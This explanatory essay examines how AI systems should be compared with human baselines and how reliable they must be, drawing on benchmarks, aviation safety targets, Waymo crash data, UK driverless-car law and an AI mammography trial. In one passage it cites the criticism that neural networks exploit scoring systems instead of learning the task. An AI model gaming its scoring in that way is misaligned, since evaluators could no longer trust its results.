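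It isn't always clear which parts of a test keep people or models from showing a skill. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. Whether the models failed at analogy depends on whether counting is part of the skill or an obstacle to showing it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Testing the models again with a counting tool would help.

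The difference can be large for current models as well. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when the surrounding software carried forward only the notes it had saved. When the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost. A person taking the test doesn't lose their train of thought after each move, so the second setup seems fairer for comparisons with people. On 96 per cent of the levels, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

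Test conditions can hide human abilities too. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes an experiment in which people moved around a simulated home. Those who had to memorise the objects in it later recalled fewer than people who came across the same objects while searching for something. So a memory test that requires deliberate memorising may underestimate how much people remember in ordinary life.

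An even larger difference appeared in mice. In a standard laboratory task with two choices, mice typically take about 10,000 trials over several weeks to reach 67 per cent accuracy. Mice that were free to explore a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient route to a reward after receiving it about ten times. As Carvalho and Lampinen acknowledge, the tasks may be too different for a direct comparison of speeds to mean much. But someone who had seen only the first experiment would have badly underestimated how quickly mice can learn.

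### Exaggerated standards and easy excuses

People often compare machines with an imaginary person who learns instantly, reasons clearly and can always explain their actions. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) calls this bias *anthropofabulation*: judging a nonhuman against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Buckner finds it in four common criticisms of neural networks: they need too much data, specially altered inputs fool them, nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and they exploit the scoring system instead of learning the task.

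Buckner replies that human decisions are opaque too, and that people are notorious for exploiting scoring systems. For example, a call-centre worker whose bonus depends on the number of calls might hang up on difficult customers. These are good replies to anyone who thinks only machines have these faults.

The criticism about data is harder to answer. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself. Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that humans learn from more examples than people usually assume. This is probably true, but the correction would have to be very large to make up for a factor of 2,000.

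Millière and Rathkopf describe a related bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a machine's ability because it works differently from a person's. If a model has learned a general method of addition, it can add, even if no schoolchild would do it that way. A model that had only stored the answers to a huge number of sums would fail on any sum it hadn't stored. We can therefore tell the two apart by testing them on new sums, without asking whether either resembles human thinking.

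The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure of a machine because people fail too. If a bookkeeper enters one invoice in 500 incorrectly and a model enters one in 20 incorrectly, the model's error rate is 25 times as high, so the comparison with people counts against it.

Someone can also explain away failures indefinitely by suggesting a new obstacle each time. The remedy is to remove the obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone concludes that this difference between chimpanzees and humans was real. If a model still fails when given the same instructions, examples and tools as people, we should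 draw the same conclusion, at least until someone finds a better explanation.

The distinction between competence and performance hardly matters for many practical decisions. A patient who receives the wrong dose is no better off even if the model would have calculated it correctly with a different prompt. A hospital therefore needs to test the model with the software and instructions its staff will use, and compare it with nurses working under the hospital's normal conditions.

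### Paid work as a standard

One possible human standard is work that people have already been paid to do. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of freelance projects of this kind. An AI agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

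Human level on this measure is below 100 per cent, so a model that scores 41.3 per cent is more than 41.3 per cent of the way there. If two equally good freelancers did every project, and the judges always preferred one result to the other, the second freelancer's work would be judged at least as good as the first's on half the projects. If the judges called a fifth of the projects a tie, the figure would be 60 per cent. A model that scored 100 per cent would have equalled or beaten the professional on every project, so it would be considerably better than human level.

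So Fable 5.2 may be closer to an ordinary freelancer than its score suggests. How close depends on what a second freelancer would score, which could also be well below half if the original professionals were unusually good. An average can also hide important differences between types of project. A model might do nearly all the writing projects well and nearly all the architectural drawings badly, and a client who needs drawings would learn little from the overall score.

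An employer may want to compare models with its own employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The same models could still score highly on freelance projects, because an employee has usually had months to learn what colleagues want, unlike a freelancer hired for a single job. To find out whether the models lack skill or only familiarity with the organisation, one could give a capable newcomer the same tasks and instructions.

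### When the experts disagree

Some fields have no answer key, so researchers use expert opinion as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

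To get the human figure, Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and had four of them score each proposal from 1 to 5. At first, when researchers preferred one of two proposals, they agreed on which was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

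After the discussions, when a researcher was strongly confident of a preference, researchers from outside that discussion agreed with it 68 per cent of the time. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues also required the scores to differ by at least two points, which helped raise the estimate to 77 per cent. For that estimate, they often had to compare scores from two people, one for each proposal. In the 50 of those pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

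Fable 5's 60 per cent and the researchers' original 53 per cent come from different sets of pairs, so we can't conclude that Fable 5 did better. The 92 pairs are ones on which a researcher had a clear and confident preference, so they should be easier for people than a random selection.

A score of 77 per cent also doesn't mean that researchers choose the worse proposal 23 per cent of the time. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher recognises it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

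q² + (1 − q)².

This equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. On these assumptions each researcher is right 87 per cent of the time, and even a perfect judge would match the labels only that often. Fable 5's score of 60 per cent would mean that it was right about 64 per cent of the time, so errors in the labels wouldn't explain why it did worse than people. But researchers who trained in the same places may share mistakes, in which case they are less accurate than their agreement suggests. A model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right, and this test would count it as wrong.

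Fable 5 did poorly partly because, like the other models, it gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question about AI safety. The models had the same instructions as the researchers, which were not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent, so it must have done very badly on the other 18. It also improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer.

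Newer models have not closed the gap. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, a model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so small differences between models may be luck. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so a score reliably below that would suggest that the model's choices consistently favored something the researchers didn't value.

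The researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time for people or models to form a considered opinion. Someone deciding whether to spend six months on a project would presumably take longer and look up earlier work, and a model could do the same. The 77 per cent is a baseline for quick judgements by fairly experienced people, and nobody yet knows whether the gap would widen or disappear if people and models had a day for each pair.

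## How reliable AI should have to be

Suppose a hospital finds that its radiologists miss 4 per cent of fractures on X-rays and that a model misses 3 per cent under the same conditions. The model is more accurate, but the hospital still has to decide whether missing 3 per cent is good enough. It might require the model to match its radiologists, to do much better, or to meet a target that doesn't depend on how radiologists perform. In a clinic without a radiologist, even missing 10 per cent might be acceptable.

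### Matching the people a machine replaces

The main argument for holding machines to the human standard is that a missed fracture harms a patient just as much when a person missed it as when a machine did. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the job, and its mistakes are no worse, then rejecting it means more patients are harmed.

Waiting for a better machine can also lead to deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in a region, and driverless cars would cause 800 if they did all the driving. If the region bans the cars for five years, until they would cause only 200 a year, up to 1,000 more people will die during the ban than if the cars had been allowed immediately. The real number would be much smaller, though still above zero, because nobody could replace every car at once.

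A machine can be as safe as people on average while shifting risk from one group to another. Self-driving cars that halved deaths among their passengers but doubled deaths among cyclists might cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers, but cyclists would have good reason to object.

### When the alternative is nobody

A lower standard makes sense where no qualified person is available. Suppose 100 people in a remote district have a serious illness, and 20 of them would travel to a clinic without being told to. If a model recognises 60 per cent of cases and everyone follows its advice, 60 people will go. A doctor would do better, but 40 more people go than would have without the model.

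A model that recognised only 15 per cent of cases would do harm, because it would reassure most of the 20 people who would otherwise have gone. So a model can fail even the lower standard of being better than nothing. That standard also stops applying once a doctor is available, and a health authority shouldn't use a mediocre model as a reason never to hire one.

### One failure in a billion hours

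We expect a pocket calculator to be right every time, regardless of how accurate a clerk is, because even cheap calculators already meet that standard. Aviation regulators also set a target that does not depend on how well people perform. The probability that an aircraft system fails catastrophically should be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

Aviation regulators set a target of about one occurrence in a billion flight hours for each possible catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems. They based it on the past record of aircraft, not on a comparison between a machine and a pilot. According to their guidance, serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each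 a hundredth of that rate.

Testing alone can't show that a system meets it. If a system fails once in a billion hours on average, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is about

e^(−n/1,000,000,000).

A system that fails once per billion hours on average has about a 5 per cent chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. Engineers would therefore have to run a system for that long, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is no worse than one per billion hours.

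Engineers rely on careful design and backups. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if just 1 per cent of failures affect both computers, for example because they share a power supply, they will fail together about once in ten million hours, a hundred times more often than the target of once in a billion hours allows.

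Nobody has evidence of this kind for a language model, and no doctor could meet such a target either. The target is sensible for a component whose failure alone would bring down an aircraft, but in medical diagnosis it would exclude every doctor as well as every machine. Where one mistake would be catastrophic, designers can often add checks so that no single person or model can make it alone.

### Shared mistakes and large numbers

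People who want machines to meet a higher standard than humans often point out that copies of a program make the same mistakes. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10 per cent of cancers, and a woman has further tests if either of them sees something suspicious. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent of cancers. If the hospital runs one model twice instead, and the model also misses 10 per cent, the second run may miss exactly the same cancers. The hospital would then still miss 10 per cent, although it could truthfully say that two readings had taken place.

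Two different models would probably fall somewhere in between. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, close to what studies of different models have found, both would miss 4.6 per cent. Human radiologists aren't fully independent either, since a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see. Using two readers also increases false alarms. If each wrongly recalls 5 per cent of healthy women, two independent readers will recall nearly 10 per cent between them.

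A hospital that wants a model as a second reader should consider how far its errors overlap with the first reader's, as well as its overall error rate. Suppose the first reader is a radiologist who misses 10 per cent of cancers. If a model misses 12 per cent, independently of her, 1.2 per cent would go undetected by both. If another model misses only 5 per cent, but she misses all of those too, 5 per cent would go undetected, so the less accurate model would be the better second reader.

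The other common argument is about scale. Suppose a doctor sees 2,000 patients a year and makes a mistake with 2 per cent of them, or 40 patients. A system with half her error rate and ten thousand times as many patients would make 200,000 mistakes a year, but 10,000 doctors with her error rate would make 400,000 while seeing the same 20 million patients. The size of the system's total is therefore no reason to prefer the doctors.

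The two differ more when something new goes wrong. Suppose a faulty update makes the system recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine that one patient in a hundred needs, and nobody notices for a week. About 3,850 people would get the wrong dose. A doctor who wrongly thought that dose was safe would see about 20 such patients in a year, and a pharmacist would probably correct her before long.

The system would still have made only about 204,000 mistakes that year, so it would have the better record per patient. But 3,850 dangerous doses could do more damage than 200,000 minor mistakes, and hospitals might not be able to treat so many poisoned patients at once. The developer could reduce this danger by using each update on 1 per cent of patients first, so that about 38 people would get the wrong dose that week. Large scale is therefore a reason to require gradual releases and quick detection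 of faults, as well as a low error rate.

Accountability is also often weaker for machines. A surgeon who operates drunk knows she can lose her licence and go to prison. A program faces no such penalty, and its developer faces one only if the law makes the developer responsible and someone can find out what went wrong. If the hospital blames the developer, and the developer says the hospital misused the program, an injured patient may get nothing. Legislators can change this, but until they do, it is reasonable to require more reliability from a machine than from a person.

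### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain wrote a human standard for self-driving vehicles into law with the Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the phrase comes from the legal benchmark for human drivers.

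The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, emphasises that a competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Law Commissions, which advise on changes to the law, had earlier considered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to them wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

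Critics told the department that the "careful and competent" standard was unambitious, given that machines don't get tired or drunk. Others feared that a stricter rule would delay vehicles that might save lives. Manufacturers objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or explained how to measure it. The department agreed with the manufacturers. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation, which would require safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver" and could come into force in early 2027.

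Some people wanted a number instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met the target. A rough calculation supports its view. In the American cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, by Waymo's estimate. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.63 such crashes in a trial of 3 million miles, with a 53 per cent chance of having none. Completing the trial without a serious crash would therefore be little evidence that a driverless car was safer than a human driver.

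Officials will therefore judge how a vehicle behaves. The draft has ten principles, including obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The department believes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers.

An examiner can pass a learner driver after about 40 minutes on the road because someone who handles junctions and roundabouts well can usually cope with a flooded lane too. This inference is weaker for machines, because the gaps in their abilities are less predictable. Simulations and trials can cover many more situations than a driving test, but the government will also have to monitor self-driving vehicles once they are in use.

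The Act requires the government to report every year on how the vehicles perform, and allows it to demand data and impose penalties. The transport minister Justin Madders confirmed at a debate on 25 November 2026 that monitoring will continue once the vehicles are on the road (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). The Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, complained that the draft principles set no requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The complaint is reasonable, because a badly aligned sensor could make a well-designed car dangerous.

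The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025). Companies can apply for permits to run passenger services before then, but in London they also need the consent of the city's transport authority. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was "unconvinced" that safety figures from American cities would carry over to London's complicated streets.

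### Waymo's record and its critics

Most of those figures come from Waymo. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death. Its cars had about three, or 95 per cent fewer. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

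The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also compared driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report crashes they should. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

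The 1,692 records were reduced to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, of which 22 per cent were judged possibly serious enough to report. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

| Type of crash or claim | Human benchmark | Reduction |
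|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 | All drivers, same areas | 95% |
| Any injury, to June 2026 | All drivers, corrected for unreported crashes | 82% |
| Police-reportable, 2021–24 | All drivers, same urban areas | 68% |
| Insurance claims for injury, 25.3 million miles | All drivers | 92% |
| Insurance claims for injury, 25.3 million miles | Drivers of the latest cars | 90% |

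*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the insurance figures. Comparing Waymo only with drivers of the latest cars lowers the reduction from 92 to 90 per cent, so little of it is due to Waymo's cars being new while many people drive old ones without modern safety features.

Another dispute is about unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city.

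The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure how its cars change current road safety. The company can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10 per cent of the miles but have 50 per cent of the crashes. The other drivers then have 50 per cent of the crashes over 90 per cent of the miles, so their crash rate is about 56 per cent of the average. A car with 82 per cent fewer crashes per mile than average would still have about 68 per cent fewer than these drivers, but a car with only 35 per cent fewer than average would have more than they do.

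That is the figure Teoh and colleagues found for San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reductions were 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction, but this covers only crashes with injuries, over a longer period. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the rate for the whole urban area. Crashes are generally more common in dense districts, so Teoh and colleagues' comparison may be unfair to Waymo there.

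The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two further limits of the insurers' study. The first is that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period. The researchers also left freeways out of the human figures, so their comparison is fair for ordinary streets but doesn't cover freeways. The second is that the cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to get hurt. That can't explain the fall in police-reportable crashes, or the 93 per cent fall that Waymo reports in crashes that injure pedestrians.

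There is too little evidence about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so fifty million miles of ordinary driving would produce fewer than one death on average. It therefore means little that Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes. We also can't use their results to judge Waymo's competitors, most of which don't publish how far their cars drive.

On the streets where Waymo operates, its cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers. They probably do better than careful drivers too, though this depends on estimates that nobody has been able to check. Both claims would need separate evidence in a city with snow or very different streets.

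### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Researchers can make such comparisons better in medicine, because they can assign patients at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the usual practice. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a cancer risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

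Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The trial measured radiologists and AI working together, so nobody had to estimate how often they make the same mistakes. If they had often missed the same cancers, the results would have been worse.

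The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent may overstate the benefit. In these percentages, a cancer counts as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screenings. Such cancers were only 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

For every 1,000 cancers in the group without AI, screening found 738 and missed 262. In an AI group of the same size, screening would miss 12 per cent fewer, or about 231. Those missed cancers were 19.5 per cent of the AI group's total, so screening must have found about 950. Screening with AI therefore found over 200 more cancers but missed only about 31 fewer. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening anyway, and finding them early may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone.

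Even so, the trial gives good evidence that screening with AI is at least about as safe as the usual practice and takes far less of radiologists' time. That is enough to meet the human standard. The trial doesn't show that the AI could work without radiologists, because nobody in it relied on the AI alone.

### Whether stricter demands are a double standard

After the insurers' study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause (*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

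Philosophers have had a similar dispute about explanations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. They thought a machine should give the kind of explanation we accept from a person. For example, a bank whose program refuses someone a loan should be able to tell her that her income was too low, but it needn't explain what every number inside the program does.

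In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) replied that in some situations machines should have to be more transparent than people. For example, if a driver hits a cyclist and explains that he didn't see her, investigators may not need to know what happened in his brain. But if a driverless car hits a cyclist, thousands of other cars may be running the same software. Investigators need to know which part of it failed so that the developer can correct it before another car does the same thing.

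Demanding more reliability from AI than from people is a double standard only if the reason for the demand is equally true of people. Rejecting a medical program because it sometimes makes mistakes, or because nobody fully understands how it reaches its conclusions, would mean rejecting doctors too. But one fault in the program could harm thousands of patients in a week, and that objection doesn't apply to an individual doctor.

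Some of the public's strictness has other causes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them rely on a statistical model instead. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though the model was more accurate than they were. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

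Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Distrust of machines seems to come mainly from seeing them fail.

Reacting more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's is partly reasonable, because a program may repeat its mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, whereas a person's slip may never happen again. But the participants in Dietvorst and his colleagues' study could see that the model did better overall, so the risk of repetition doesn't fully justify their choice.

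Such reactions affect which machines stay in use. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company might therefore aim to exceed the human standard just to keep public support. The Department for Transport cites a survey suggesting that making the vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support for them. But more people would die if a regulator delayed a safer car only because people dislike being killed by machines more than by drivers.

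### Deciding about a particular system

These arguments suggest four things to do before relying on a system:

1. Name the alternative, meaning what would actually happen without it.
2. Compare how often each makes mistakes and how much harm the mistakes do.
3. Find out whether the system makes the same mistakes as its other copies and as the people who check it.
4. Find out who would notice a mistake, who could stop the system, and who would have to compensate the victims.

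Suppose a hospital is considering a model to read chest X-rays taken at night. Its radiologists don't look at them until the morning, so the alternative is a junior doctor in the emergency department. Of 100 patients a year who arrive with a collapsed lung, she misses 30 and the model would miss 20. She raises 200 false alarms a year, and the model would raise 500. The model would prevent 10 missed cases but add 300 false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a collapsed lung is worse than 30 false alarms. A false alarm here usually means another scan, so most doctors would probably agree that the missed case is worse.

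The hospital could also use both the junior doctor and the model. If their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 6 of the 100 patients. If she misses everyone the model misses, together they will miss 20, and her reading will add only more false alarms. The hospital can find out how much their mistakes overlap by running the model for a few months without acting on its results, and comparing both sets of readings with the radiologists' reports.

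Those reports would also reveal most mistakes within hours, provided someone collects them and has the authority to switch the model off. The contract should state whether the hospital or the developer pays when a patient is harmed. If the hospital later ends the morning readings to save money, nobody will be checking the model any more, and the hospital will have to make the decision again.
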